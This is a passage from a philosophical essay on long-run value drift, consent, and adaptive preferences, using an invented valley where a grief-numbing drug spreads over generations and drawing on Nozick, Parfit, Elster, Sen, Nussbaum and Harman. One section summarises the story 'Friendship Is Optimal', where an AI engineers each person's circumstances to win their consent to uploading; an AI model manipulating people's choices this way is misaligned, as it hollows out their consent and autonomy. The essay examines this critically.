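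A low correlation doesn't prove that the founders would reject the result, because they may not have cared about most of the questions. The assumption that each generation's departures are independent is also doubtful. Surveys show many countries moving in the same direction for decades. The resemblance fades faster if departures keep adding up in this way, and more slowly if each generation tends to undo its parents' changes.

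The outlook is very different if something pulls values back. Without such a pull, the random walk described earlier was typically 10 units from its start after a hundred generations and still moving away. Now suppose that each generation first returns a tenth of the way towards the founders' values and then takes its random step of one unit. The typical distance levels off at

1 / √(1 − 0.9²) ≈ 2.3 units

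and stays there however many generations follow. Human biology might supply such a pull, and so might a scripture that every generation reads afresh.

People can't easily tell whether they have such an anchor. If half of the variation in the answers comes from something that never changes, the correlation with the founders can't fall below 0.5. Neighbouring generations could still have a correlation of 0.98, as before, but after a hundred generations the correlation with the founders would be 0.51 instead of 0.13. A generation that compared itself only with its parents would see the same small differences with or without the anchor.

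### If people could edit the anchor

Some people fear that technology will remove the biological limits on how far human values can change. Drugs such as Ozempic already weaken hunger, and later drugs, gene editing or brain implants might alter aggression, jealousy, loyalty or boredom. People would have good reasons to use them. Most would probably be glad to see less cruelty and prejudice, and parents who could prevent a tendency to psychopathy in their child might think it negligent not to.

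Now suppose people have superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than any person, and it faithfully does what living people want. It helps them design each change, then does what they want after the change. (Such AI may also shape people's wishes, which is a further problem.) At each step, most people endorse the change after careful reflection. After enough steps, their descendants might share almost none of our values, and we might reject their way of life even if we fully understood it.

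This goes further than the story of the valley, where nobody thought very hard. Here people reflect at every step, but that doesn't stop them from reaching an end they would have rejected at the start, because they judge each step by the values they hold by then.

Whether values would wander so far depends on how the changes interact. Values might settle down, keep moving in one direction, swing back and forth, or vary unpredictably within stable limits. The case for endless wandering relies partly on the number of ways in which values can differ. A random walk on a line or a flat grid is certain to return to its starting point eventually. On a three-dimensional grid, the chance of ever returning is only about one in three, and it falls as the number of dimensions rises. Human values can vary in a great many ways, so if they wander at random, they are unlikely to come back. They might stop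 only on reaching values whose holders don't want any further change. That would be lock-in, a state in which values can no longer change, and nobody would have chosen the values that were locked in.

Nobody has a model that can give a probability for such a future, so any estimate, whether about one half or near zero, is a hunch about how the system would behave.

One reply is that an AI this capable would understand that we don't want to gradually lose everything we care about, and would warn us or find a way to prevent it. That seems right for the early steps, when people still share our worry. Later, it is unclear whose wishes the AI should follow, because the people then alive may not object to the next change, and holding them to our wishes would lock in our values.

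Another reply is that sensible people change their means and their appetites, but not their ultimate goals. A man who takes a drug to feel less hungry does so for his health, and hunger was never one of his goals. But many people can't say which of their desires are ultimate, and some deliberately try to change even those, as many religious believers do when they pray to want different things. Still, the reply shows that people can edit their desires without drifting. If they always chose changes by the same ultimate standards, they would be like the person on the line who stops after one move.

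The process might also stop once people had repaired the faults that make human nature a poor fit for modern life. But people change things because of fashion as well as to fix faults, and some changes make them want more.

Variety also offers some comfort. If human communities separated and changed in different directions, whatever we would miss most might survive in at least one of them. But they would have to separate before they had all made the same changes, and then stay apart.

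### When a change alters the next decision

In the line example, people's point of view moves but their appetite for change stays the same, so every move is 5 units long. Changes to the mind could also affect how people decide on further changes.

Suppose a treatment that reduces fear becomes popular. People feel better, but they also become a little more impulsive because they are less afraid of bad consequences. The people who make the next generation's decisions about treatment are then more impulsive than their parents were.

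In an invented example, the first generation gives a possible harm three times as much weight as an equal benefit. Doctors offer them a mild treatment with a benefit of 4 and an expected harm of 1. They score it at 4 − 3 = +1 and accept. A stronger treatment has a benefit of 6 and an expected harm of 3, so they score it at 6 − 9 = −3 and refuse. But the mild treatment, as a side effect, halves the weight people give to harm, from 3 to 1.5. Their children, who also receive the mild treatment, know nothing new about the stronger one, but they score it at 6 − 4.5 = +1.5 and accept it.

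If the stronger treatment lowers their caution again, the third generation will accept something riskier still. The steps can therefore grow larger, and an early decision that looked modest may lead to much more drastic ones. The same could happen with other traits. A government might encourage treatments that make people more willing to conform, and conformity could make them more distrustful of outsiders. Later generations would then have less sympathy with the outsiders who object.

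The link between less fear and more impulsiveness is an assumption, and a treatment could have the opposite effect. A society that made itself more cautious would become less likely to approve the next change, and might stop early. Some Parkinson's patients gamble compulsively while taking dopamine drugs, which shows that a treatment can alter how people take risks. Their families and doctors, who haven't taken the drug, can see that something is wrong. That safeguard would be lost if everyone took the treatment.

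In the valley, the assembly that emptied after the stronger dose was the place where people would have argued about the next one.

### Opting, converting and drifting

Individuals also reach outcomes they never decided on. In *Opting*, the philosopher Ullmann-Margalit sorts life-changing decisions by what people are aware of when they make them.

Someone opts, in Ullmann-Margalit's sense, when she makes a choice that she knows is likely to transform her beliefs and desires and can't be undone. Afterwards, she still judges how her life has gone against the option she turned down. One of Ullmann-Margalit's tentative examples is King Edward VIII, who gave up the throne for the woman he loved.

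A convert also knows his life is about to change, but he doesn't feel he has a choice, and he comes to see his earlier life as wrong or wicked. Ullmann-Margalit suspects that when Tolstoy went to live as a peasant, he was more like a convert than like someone weighing two options.

A person who drifts knows that she is making decisions but doesn't think that any of them is a big one. Only in retrospect can she see that together they settled the shape of her life. Ullmann-Margalit cites reports of people who ended up in a career or a marriage without ever having made a definite decision about it, and of offenders who never at any stage decided on a life of crime. (Drifting in this sense concerns how someone decides. It can lead to value drift, but a person could also drift into a career and keep the values she always had.)

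The valley's people drifted into giving up mourning without ever voting on it. If they had faced that question directly, they would have had to opt, and people who opt can at least see the loss they are accepting. In *Big Decisions* (2006), a later version of the essay, a man puts off having children because he doesn't want to become as boring as his friends did when they had theirs. He eventually has a child, becomes boring, and is happy. He had rejected that result in advance, as the founders would have, but he knew he was risking it when he had the child.

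Ullmann-Margalit suggests that people who find such a choice overwhelming break it into smaller, reversible steps. A couple might live together before they marry, and an academic with an offer from a foreign university might first teach there for a term. This is sensible advice, but people also moved 50 units along the line by small, reversible steps. Nobody went back, because from each new point a step back of 5 units scored −5 − 2.5 = −7.5.

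Small steps therefore protect people only if they keep the whole journey in view and judge it partly by the values they set out with. The academic can do this, since she knows that the term abroad is a trial and her friends at home will tell her if she has changed. A society would need people or records to do the same for it over generations, and the people would have to care what the records said. (Whether an earlier generation may bind later ones to its own standards is a question about commitment.)

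People may also resist further steps once they see where earlier ones have led. Ben-Menahem (2020), in *Changing one's mind*, argues that people can criticise their standards from within, by noticing that those standards lead to results they dislike. She is objecting to Ullmann-Margalit's view that people can't justify their most basic standards by reasons, because any reasons would rest on those same standards. Ben-Menahem points to people who lost faith in patriotism, communism or life on a kibbutz. Most of them questioned the foundations of their beliefs only after seeing where those beliefs had led.

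If Ben-Menahem is right, people can turn back from a path they approved at every step, as long as it leads somewhere they dislike by the standards they hold when they get there. Someone who became a communist to end oppression and then learned about the labour camps had reason to turn back. The valley's people had no such reason, because by the time their assembly emptied, they thought of argument as bad manners and took the empty assembly as a sign that everyone was getting along.

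## What consent justifies and what it leaves out

A defender of the valley's fifth generation can point out that every widow who took the drug asked for it, and that everyone since has been free to stop. She doesn't have to argue that calm is better than grief. If consent and the freedom to stop are enough to make a future acceptable, the founders' horror is not a reason to interfere.

### The case for consent

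A doctor who slips the drug into a widow's tea may make her happier, but he uses her to carry out his own idea of a good life. If he asks first, he treats her life as hers to run. This distinction comes from Kant's idea that people are ends in themselves and not merely means to someone else's goals, and LibreTexts' *Anarchy State and Utopia (Robert Nozick)* connects Nozick's defence of free exchange to the same idea.

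Consent also works among people who disagree about values. If changes had to promote the true good, the founders and their descendants would argue over what that good is. They could agree much more easily that no one may drug a neighbour against her will. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, Nozick later divided ethics into layers and held that a society may enforce only the first. He called this layer the "ethics of respect", and it consists of rights against interference.

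Finally, requiring consent restrains the powerful. Suppose the founders had appointed guardians to block any change they would have hated. The guardians would have had to decide which changes those were, punish people who made them anyway, and hold office for generations after the founders died. Under a consent rule, a government or company that wants to change human nature has to persuade people one at a time, and each of them can refuse.

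### Just steps from a just start

Nozick gave the classic argument that voluntary steps can justify their result. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he argues that whether people are entitled to what they own depends on how they came to own it. If they first acquired things fairly and have since only traded them or given them away, the outcome is just, however unequal it looks. "Whatever arises from a just situation by just steps is itself just," he writes, comparing this to logic, where valid steps from true premises lead only to true conclusions. The steps must actually have happened, so a thief can't keep his loot on the grounds that his victims could have given it to him.

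Nozick asks readers to imagine their favourite distribution of wealth, and then a million people who each pay 25 cents to watch the basketball player Wilt Chamberlain. He ends the season with $250,000, more than anyone else has. The spectators were entitled to their money and chose to spend it this way, and everyone else still has what they had before. Nozick concludes that nobody can maintain a favoured pattern without continually interfering in people's lives. Likewise, preserving the year of mourning in the valley would have meant continually stopping widows from getting the drug.

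Nozick's argument is a strong one against force, but it doesn't show that the founders should approve of the result. Valid reasoning preserves the truth of its premises but not always their obviousness, so a mathematician can start from obvious assumptions, take only obvious steps, and reach a surprising theorem. Similarly, just steps can preserve justice without preserving the founders' approval. The founders could accept Nozick's argument and still think their descendants had made a terrible mistake, though they could not claim that anyone had wronged them.

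Nozick also describes a society in which the founders might have less to fear. He lists people as different as Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, Moses and the baseball player Yogi Berra, and doubts that one kind of community could be best for them all. He proposes a framework in which people may found any community they like, join any that will have them, and leave when they wish. Even if one way of life were best for everybody, he argues, people would be more likely to find it by trying many and abandoning the failures than by designing it in advance. Communities may be strict with their members, so some of the founders could start a village that bans the drug.

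That village might change too. Nozick admits that "don't join" is a better answer than "leave" to someone who dislikes a community, because a person who has spent much of her life there has friends and roots. His remedy is a contract in which anyone who joins can insist on compensation if the community later departs from an agreed structure, and can use the money to move away. This would help a founder who lived to see the assembly empty, but it does less for her grandchildren, who did not sign the contract and may not want the old structure.

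### What makes consent valid

Agreement counts as consent only if the person understands what she is agreeing to, is capable of deciding, and has a real alternative. The widow should know that the drug might change how she feels about her husband as well as how well she sleeps. She may not be capable of deciding in the week after the funeral. And if her landlord evicts tenants who cry at night, her agreement is weak evidence of what she wants.

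People disagree most about what counts as a real alternative. For Nozick, a choice made from few options is involuntary only if the people who narrowed the options had no right to act as they did. He imagines 26 women and 26 men who all want to marry and who all rank the other sex in the same order. The two favourites marry each other, then the next two, and so on down to the last pair. Those two would each have preferred any of the other 25, but on Nozick's view they still marry voluntarily, because everyone else had a right to turn them down.

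He takes the same view of a worker who must take a job or starve, as long as everyone else acted within their rights. Many people would stop agreeing with him here. The worker's consent may bind her to a contract, but it is weak evidence that she welcomes the life it leads to, because she would otherwise starve.

Even when all three conditions seem to hold, small details such as the design of a form can affect what people choose. In a 2013 study, Scott Halpern and colleagues asked seriously ill patients to choose between care aimed at comfort and care aimed at prolonging life. Comfort care was chosen by 77% of patients when the form had it already ticked, 66% when neither box was ticked, and 43% when life extension was ticked. The researchers then explained what they had done and offered everyone the chance to change their answer, but only two of the 132 patients did.

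Perhaps many patients had no firm preference and were content with either kind of care. If so, whoever designed the form made much of the decision for them, and telling them so afterwards changed almost nothing. One form matters little, but a society that makes many such choices in a row may end up roughly where the designers of its forms steered it.

### Agreeing to each step without agreeing to the path

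Someone can consent to each of two things without consenting to both together. A woman may be willing to lend her car on Saturday or on Sunday, but not on both days. Consent differs from truth in this respect, since two claims that are each true are also true together. The ten small moves towards calm are a longer example, because people liked each move but would have refused all ten at once.

Over several generations the problem gets worse, because different people consent to different steps and nobody is in a position to consent to the whole series. The widows agreed to a treatment for grief, and their grandchildren agreed to a stronger dose.

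The defender can answer that hardly anyone consents to a whole path in important matters. People who marry don't agree in advance to each of the next forty years. They accept a risk, and we don't call the marriage involuntary just because it turned out differently than they expected. She can add that if each step needed the approval of everyone who took an earlier one, the founders could veto the choices of people they will never meet.

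That seems right, but it assumes that people know roughly what risk they are taking. If one treatment makes people less cautious, and so more likely to accept a stronger one, a patient who hasn't heard about that effect doesn't fully understand even the first treatment. The valley's doctor could have told the widows what he expected their children to ask for next. Every twenty years, the valley's residents could also have listened to a reading of the early records and then voted on the whole direction of change since the founding.

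Such procedures could remove much of this problem within one lifetime. They help less over five generations, because forecasts get worse the further ahead they look and the people voting on the whole path would judge it by values that the path had produced in them.

### What other people's choices do to those who decline

Each step on a consent-respecting path needs agreement only from the people it directly changes. The step may leave other people with worse options. Nozick concedes in a footnote that a transfer between two people might alter what a third can do.

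In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter gave a simple account of how such effects spread. A person's threshold is the number or proportion of others who must act before she does. In his example of a riot, some people start on their own, others join once a few have started, and respectable citizens may wait until nearly everyone has joined.

Suppose 100 people in the valley, numbered 0 to 99, are deciding whether to start a calming treatment. Each person starts once the number of others who have started reaches her own number. Person 0 starts alone, which is enough for person 1 to start. Those two are enough for person 2, and so on until all 100 have started.

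They look like a community that wanted the treatment, but most of them may have wished that it had never caught on. Suppose, with invented numbers, that calm people enjoy each other's company, so each person who joins gains 0.4 units for every other person who has joined. But joining also costs person number i a total of i units, because some people value their temper more than others do. Anyone who stays out loses 0.6 units for every person who has joined, since she has fewer people left to argue with. If n others have joined, person i gets

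- from joining: 0.4n − i
- from staying out: −0.6n

Joining becomes at least as good as staying out once n reaches i, which gives the thresholds above. When everyone has joined, n is 99 and person i ends up with 39.6 − i. If nobody had joined, everyone would have had 0. So persons 0 to 39 are better off, while persons 40 to 99, a majority of 60, would have preferred that nobody had joined. Person 70, for instance, ends up 30.4 units worse off than if nobody had joined, but holding out alone would have left her 59.4 units worse off. She joins willingly, and nobody has lied to or threatened her.

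Whether everyone joins can also depend on a single person. If we replace person 1 with somebody who waits for two others, person 0 joins and nobody follows, although the average threshold rises only from 49.5 to 49.51. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in individual behavior can make the outcome less sensitive to such small differences between groups, presumably because someone occasionally joins on a whim and fills the gap. They also examined conditions in which collective action succeeds even though the group has only a weak interest in it.

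Nozick would reply that none of the 60 can complain of injustice. If four men propose to a woman, her answer matters greatly to all of them, but the five should not decide it by vote. The conductor Toscanini's musicians depended on him for their jobs, but that gave them no right to a say in whether he retired. By the same reasoning, missing their arguments with person 0 would not give the 60 a right to stop her from treating her bad temper.

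Few people would want to give them that right. But the reply shows only that nobody wronged the 60. A defender who also claims that everyone wanted this future has misread their consent.

People who see such a process coming can often stop it without forcing anyone. Nozick notes that people who will give to charity only if others do can sign a contract that takes effect only if the others sign too. A pact among the 60 alone would be unstable. If they all stayed out while the other 40 joined, each of the 60 would lose 24 units, and persons 40 to 63 would do better if everybody joined. A bargain with the 40 is more promising, because when everyone joins, the 60 lose 1,794 units in total and the 40 gain only 804. If people can pay each other in these units, the 60 could compensate the 40 for going without the treatment and still be better off. Better procedures could therefore remove most of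 this problem, provided that people notice it early and can get everyone to negotiate.

### People who do not yet exist

The first widows' decision to take the drug shaped the fifth generation's lives more than the widows' own, but nobody could have asked the fifth generation for consent.

A deeper difficulty is that who will exist depends partly on the choice we are trying to judge. Derek Parfit showed this in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), and philosophers call the problem it creates the non-identity problem. Each of us grew from one particular egg and sperm, so if our parents had conceived a month later, they would have had a different child. Large social changes affect who meets whom and when they have children. Parfit doubted that many people now alive would have been born if nobody had invented railways.

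If the widows had refused the drug, some of them would have remarried later or not at all, and within a few generations entirely different people would have lived in the valley. So the fifth generation can't complain that the drug made them worse off, since without it they would never have been born. The founders can't complain on their behalf either, because the descendants who would have mourned for a year are other people, who were never born.

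Parfit imagined a community that uses up its resources, lives well for a couple of centuries, and leaves later people much poorer. Those later people owe their existence to the policy, so it harms none of them, yet it seems wrong. He suggested that if the same number of people would live either way, the worse outcome is the one in which people have a lower quality of life. This principle works well for poverty. But in the valley, the founders and their descendants disagree about whether a life without mourning is worse, so applying the principle requires settling the dispute about values that consent was supposed to avoid.

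The defender can reasonably reply that children brought up to mourn for a year wouldn't have agreed to that beforehand either. If a path were unacceptable because the unborn hadn't consented to it, having descendants would be unacceptable too. The lack of consent is therefore no stronger an objection to the drug than to the old customs.

Better procedures can't supply future people's consent either. The valley could appoint a commissioner to speak for future people, and she might sensibly ask for drug-free villages and good records, which people with many different values could use. But she can't consent for people whose identity and values depend on the decision. In another footnote, Nozick imagines a "genetic supermarket" where parents order traits for their children within moral limits, and he likes that no central authority would decide what future people are like. This would divide the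 power among parents, but the children wouldn't have consented to their parents' choices any more than to a government's.

### When the change produces the person who agrees

The people who welcomed the stronger dose had grown up in a valley where hardly anyone grieved for long. The first dose had helped make them people who would agree to the second.

Nozick dealt with an extreme version of this in the thought experiment behind his framework. Each person imagines a world and the people in it, and those people may leave for worlds they imagine. The freedom to leave should prevent exploitation, but someone could imagine people who want above all to live in his world, even as abject slaves, and who would therefore never leave.

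Nozick forbids the person imagining a world from describing its people in a way that he knows will make them want to live in it, whether by definition or through the upbringing he gives them. The ban doesn't cover wants he causes unknowingly, because he can't exploit those. A similar rule in real life would forbid a ruler from conditioning his subjects to love him, but it wouldn't apply to the valley, where nobody planned the result.

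"Friendship Is Optimal", a story by the pseudonymous author Iceman, describes a consent rule followed by an AI far cleverer than the people it asks. The AI, CelestAI, has instructions to satisfy people's values "through friendship and ponies". It may not upload people (move their minds into its computers) unless they agree. It keeps to this rule, but before asking, it works out what would persuade each person and arranges for that to happen. Uploaded people live among companions the AI has created to suit them, much like the made-to-order people Nozick bans. Each person who accepts also leaves Earth a little emptier for those who refuse, as in the example of the calming treatment.

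CelestAI arguably manipulates people, which would make their consent invalid. An AI in its position could instead use only true statements and good arguments, choosing which ones to present and when, as human advocates do. Human advocates often fail, but such an AI might rarely fail. Suppose it could get a yes from 99 in 100 of the people who would be better off uploaded, and from 98 in 100 of those who would be worse off. A yes would then be almost no evidence that uploading was good for the person who agreed to it. Independent advice and a limit on how often the AI may ask would help, but only if the advisers could keep up with the AI's arguments.

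(Iceman has since retracted the story as a forecast, arguing that today's language models work nothing like CelestAI. The problem with consent doesn't depend on the forecast.)

The defender can reply that everyone's values were shaped by something. If an earlier change in a person invalidates their consent, no adult's consent counts, and neither does the founders' refusal, since parents and teachers shaped their values too. She is right that change alone can't disqualify someone. To decide which changes do, we would need an account of legitimate value change, meaning change that is acceptable because of how it came about.

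When a change is reversible, procedures can avoid much of this problem within a single life. A doctor can ask a widow before she takes the drug, let it wear off after a month, and ask again. She can then compare the two conditions while the drug isn't affecting her judgement. After five generations, nobody in the valley has experienced both conditions. The valley's people could leave one village untreated and ask its residents what they think of everyone else, but those residents would judge by the old values, and the others could fairly ask why those values should decide. The others might also say they are happy as they are, but how much that shows depends on what made them happy.

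## Adaptive preferences and when contentment counts as evidence

The valley's fifth generation is glad to live there. If their gladness were enough to show that the valley had turned out well, very few futures could count as bad, because people can become fond of almost any life they grew up with.

On one theory of welfare, it does settle the matter. If a good life consists in having what you want, then people who have what they want live well, however they came to want it. On most other theories, contentment is only evidence. A woman who has good health, close friends and interesting work will usually be glad of her life, so her gladness is a sign that she has such things. How good a sign it is depends on how often people with bad lives are glad too:

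odds that her life is good = odds before she spoke × P(glad | good life) / P(glad | bad life)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that we initially think a woman's life is as likely to be good as bad, and that 95% of people with good lives are glad of them. If only 30% of people with bad lives are glad of theirs, learning that she is glad of hers raises the probability that her life is good from 50% to 76%. If people adapt so well that 90% of those with bad lives are glad of them, the probability rises only to 51%.

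### The fox and the grapes

In the fable, a starving fox sees ripe grapes hanging out of reach, decides that they are sour and walks away. The social theorist Jon Elster, in *Sour grapes* (2016), a chapter of a book that first appeared in 1983, uses the fox to challenge utilitarians who judge a society by how well it satisfies people's wants. If someone kept the fox away from the grapes, such a utilitarian would see no loss, since the fox thinks they are sour. But he thinks so only because he is convinced that he can't have them. Elster calls a preference of this kind adaptive. (The status-quo-favouring preferences that von Weizsäcker calls "adaptive" are something else.)

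The fox doesn't notice the process and never decides to stop wanting grapes. A Stoic or a Buddhist might reach the same calm on purpose, by training herself to want less. She can admit the grapes are sweet and still do without them. Elster quotes the economist Serge-Christophe Kolm's remark that the fox's verdict would be good Buddhism if he had seen through his desire instead of deceiving himself about the fruit.

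The fable leaves it unclear what has changed in the fox. If he wrongly believes that ripe grapes are sour, tasting one would correct him. If he has stopped liking sweet things, he isn't wrong about the grapes, so tasting one wouldn't change his mind.

La Fontaine ends his version of the fable, which Elster prints at the head of the chapter, by asking whether the fox's response wasn't better than complaining. It probably was, as long as nobody could reach the grapes. But if someone could lower the vine, the fox won't ask them to, and the owner can cite the fox's indifference as a reason to leave it where it is.

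Nobody in the valley took away the option to mourn, and anyone may stop taking the drug. But a man who stops can't make his neighbours mourn with him again. If he tells himself that shared grief was always pointless, he may be dismissing it because he can't have it, as the fox did with the grapes.

### Contentment among the deprived

The economist Amartya Sen applied a similar idea to poverty. People who live with lasting hardship, such as landless labourers or wives under their husbands' control, often learn to take pleasure in small mercies and to want only what seems possible. A government that measured welfare by satisfaction would conclude that these people needed little help.

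One of Sen's examples is a survey that health researchers conducted near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began. Almost half of the widowers described their health as poor or indifferent, but fewer than 3% of the widows did. Women in the region generally had less food and medical care than men, so it is hard to believe the widows were so much healthier. Some of them may have thought it improper to complain to a stranger, in which case they knew they were ill and had not adapted.

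The philosopher Martha Nussbaum lists central capabilities, which are things everyone should be able to do or be. In *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, Nussbaum (2001) accepts that many women have not wanted some of these things for themselves. She partly avoids imposing them by making the political goal the ability to do them, so a woman who is free to take part in politics may still stay at home.

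In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Martha Nussbaum describes malnourished women in a dry part of southern India whose village had no reliable clean water. They apparently felt no anger about these conditions until a government programme encouraged them to expect more, and then they began to press for better services. Malnutrition damages people whether or not they mind it, so we don't need to decide which of the women's attitudes was authentic to answer a sceptic who says the programme merely gave them new wants.

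In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), the philosopher Serene Khader treats a person's preference as inappropriately adaptive if it conflicts with her basic flourishing, she formed it in conditions that don't support flourishing, and she would probably change it given better conditions and a chance to examine it. A woman who eats last and least because she thinks men deserve more food might fit this description. She might also be making a shrewd bargain to keep her husband's goodwill, and Khader warns outsiders against assuming that deprived people can't reason for themselves.

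Khader keeps her standard of flourishing minimal so that people from different cultures can accept it. The valley's fifth generation probably meets it, since they are healthy, safe and kind to each other. The founders could object only by arguing that the ability to grieve is as basic to flourishing as food.

### Whose contentment gets dismissed

Nearly everyone has some adaptive preferences, and most of them look harmless. A girl who longs to be a ballet dancer may grow to six foot three, take up rowing and stop caring about ballet. The philosopher Donald Bruckner argued in 2009 that many preferences of this kind are fully rational and worth pursuing. His test is the person's own appraisal of the preference. If the rower considers her love of rowing and thinks it worth having, it doesn't matter that her height gave her little choice.

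This seems right for the rower. It is less convincing for a wife whose upbringing taught her that her own wishes don't matter, because the same upbringing may lead her to approve of that belief.

Dorsey (2018), in *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring*, takes no stand on whether the standard examples are troubling, but argues that if they are, the reason can't be that people adapted. An invented comparison makes this plausible. Two women eat too little and say they are content. One adapted to a household that gave her no more, while the other has a full larder and copied her diet from a magazine. Both are malnourished, but only the first adapted to a lack of food. People can also adapt without anything being wrong, as the rower did.

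*The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* (2021) replies to Dorsey by arguing that adaptive preferences are faulty because they are irrational. Even if Dorsey is right, adaptation makes people with bad lives more likely to be glad, so people's reports that they are glad are weaker evidence that their lives are good.

The idea of adaptive preferences is easy to abuse. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes objects that people use it to explain away what disabled people say about their lives. In *Disability and adaptive preference* (2009), as Marsh reports in *What's Wrong with "You Say You're Happy, but ... " Reasoning?* (2019), she argues that this way of dismissing people applies to far too many cases. Someone could equally tell a gay man that he is happy being gay only because he has adapted to it. In later work she points out that most people in the 1950s probably thought it common sense that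 being gay was worse than being straight. A listener who doubts someone because of prejudice against her group also wrongs her, which the philosopher Miranda Fricker calls testimonial injustice.

Marsh agrees with much of this but separates two claims that a deaf woman might make. The first is that she values being deaf, and her experience is an excellent guide to that. The second is that she would have been no better off with hearing, which her experience can't establish by itself if she has never heard anything. Likewise, a hearing man who is sure that he would be less happy deaf is guessing. Better evidence would come from someone who has lived both ways, or from a survey of many people who lost their hearing.

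Marsh also points out that disabled people's testimony is mixed. In one study he cites, 58% of people with locked-in syndrome, who are conscious but almost completely paralysed, did not want doctors to resuscitate them if their hearts stopped. This suggests that people don't adapt equally well to everything, although someone can refuse resuscitation without being unhappy. It should also make us more willing to believe disabled people who say they are content, because if people in bad conditions often complain, the absence of complaint is some evidence that a person's condition isn't bad.

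Separating what is good for people from what justice entitles them to resolves part of the dispute. Begon (2015), in *What are Adaptive Preferences?*, argues that critics confuse two uses of the term: a preference may be a poor guide to a person's interests or to her fair share. A wheelchair user may know that she has no interest in the books upstairs, but the library may still owe her a lift. *Disability, rationality, and justice* (2018) describes how distrusting disabled people can be an injustice, and how taking all reported satisfaction at face value can hide oppression.

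### Reasonable gladness about a worse choice

The fox deceived himself about the grapes, and Sen's widows may have stopped noticing what they lacked. Other people can be glad of how things turned out without making either mistake, even though they should have chosen differently.

*"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning* (Harman 2009) begins with a case where future gladness is a good guide. Harman is deciding whether to work on a paper or go to a film, and she concludes that she should work because she will be glad tomorrow if she does. But a fourteen-year-old deciding whether to have a baby could reason the same way. If she has the baby, she will love the child and be glad she had it, but she should still wait until she is older.

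The mother's later gladness is reasonable because she loves her child. She may admit that her life would have gone much better if she had waited and still not wish the child away. But at fourteen she has no child to love, so she doesn't yet have that reason to be glad.

Harman traces the error to a principle she calls Reflection for Desires. It holds that if you reasonably expect to have a reasonable preference later, when you will be no worse placed to know or judge, you should have that preference now. A similar principle for beliefs is plausible because beliefs always aim at the truth, so you can treat a better-informed future self as an expert. Preferences have no such fixed aim, since what is reasonable to prefer depends partly on whom you love.

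The girl will probably be glad if she waits, too, because she will then love a different child. Harman argues that having a baby at fourteen would still be a bad choice, even if the girl would be glad either way. The strength of the gladness doesn't show which choice is better either. Harman describes Mary, a mother of four who is barely coping and knows that a fifth child would leave the whole family worse off. Mary would be more intensely glad of a fifth child than of having avoided one, because love stirs stronger feelings than prudence.

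Harman's most disputed case concerns parents who could give their deaf baby a cochlear implant, a device that lets many deaf people hear. If they decline, they will come to love a person shaped by deafness and will reasonably be glad of who she is. Harman still thinks they should choose the implant, because she believes that being deaf closes off more than it offers, a belief many deaf people reject. But her criticism of reasoning from future gladness doesn't depend on that belief, since the parents' gladness wouldn't settle the question even if declining were the better choice. She also doesn't call deaf adults' preference for their own lives misguided.

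She concludes that being glad of a choice is usually a good reason to think it was right, but that other facts can defeat that reason. These include misleading evidence, love for someone who owes their existence or character to the choice, and an inability to identify with the person one would otherwise have been. In the valley, hardly anyone can imagine being a person who mourns for a year. And if the first widows had refused the drug, different people would have lived there, and they would probably have been glad of their lives too. The fifth generation's gladness is therefore weak evidence of which path was better.

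Terlazzo (2018), in *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?*, argues that the same adaptive preference can be bad for a person from the standpoint of one time and unobjectionable from that of another. (Which standpoint should guide someone who is about to choose is a problem about transformative choice.)

### Descendants in simulated worlds

*Longtermism and the Ethics of Intergenerational Meddling* describes descendants who think the best possible life is to lie in a digital pod, in a simulated world, with an AI romantic partner. They have no hunger, loneliness or disease. This life might look like imprisonment to us. The essay raises the question of whether preventing it would protect something valuable or interfere in choices that aren't ours, which is the objection from paternalism.

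Suppose Ines, who is forty, has lived in a pod since birth. She has had the same artificial partner for fifteen years and says she wouldn't change places with anyone.

We would first want to know what else she could have had. If nearly everyone lives in a pod and she could never have met a human partner, Elster would have reason to doubt her claim that human partners are moody and dull. We could test this by giving people like her a real chance to meet some. If many soon changed their minds, their contempt was probably sour grapes. But if half of her school friends had married humans and she had turned down two proposals, he would have little reason to doubt her.

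Bruckner could accept a woman's preference even if she had no alternative, provided that she thought it worth having on honest reflection. Dorsey would say that even if the preference is bad for her, her lack of alternatives can't be the reason, so a critic has to explain what is wrong with her life itself.

A critic might say that nobody loves Ines. If her partner feels nothing and she believes otherwise, her gladness rests partly on a false belief, and Harman would discount it. If she knows he feels nothing and doesn't mind, she isn't mistaken about him, and the disagreement is about whether a good life needs someone who loves you back. Khader's minimal standard might not require that. If the pod keeps Ines healthy and she has human friends inside the simulation, her life may well meet the standard, even if she never had another option. Her life might not meet it if she has never spoken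 to another human being.

Ines could also raise the same suspicion about us. For most of history, people had no alternative to partners who snore, fall ill and die, and our fondness for such partners probably owes something to that. Marsh's distinction applies to both sides, because each of us can know that we value our own life, but neither has lived the other's.

Nussbaum would care most about whether Ines is able to live outside, even if she never does. For that, Ines would need working muscles, somewhere to live and people who would welcome her, as well as an unlocked door. If she has all of these and stays, Nussbaum's stated goal gives no reason to force her out. If she lacks them, Begon's distinction suggests that she may be entitled to a way out even if her contentment is genuine and she would never use it.

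If she were really able to leave, her contentment would also be better evidence, but by less than one might expect. Leaving would mean losing her partner of fifteen years, and people stay for love in lives that are otherwise worse than the alternative. We would learn more if young people spent a year outside before forming such attachments, although they would still judge life there by tastes they acquired in the pods.

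The people who first build the pods still could not justify them by pointing to Ines. If they build something else, other people will probably be glad of that too. Their choice will also shape the people they are choosing for, and Howard (2015) argues in *Transforming Others* that there are limits to excusing such a choice on the grounds that the other person will be glad of it.

The builders could still learn something from people who try the early pods. In *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, Harman (2015) argues that a woman deciding whether to become a mother can rely on what others tell her about the value of the experience. Harman also considers the objection that parents' gladness about their own children makes their testimony unreliable. The builders could reduce that problem by asking more specific questions, such as how people spend their days, what they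 have stopped doing, and whom they would call if the system failed.

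## Choosing when the choice will change what you value

People sometimes have to plan for a later self who won't share their values. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagines a young nineteenth-century Russian who will inherit vast estates in a few years. As a socialist, he means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically unless he revokes it with his wife's consent, and he asks her to promise never to consent. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think that he has ceased to exist and that the man asking for her consent is a corrupted later self.

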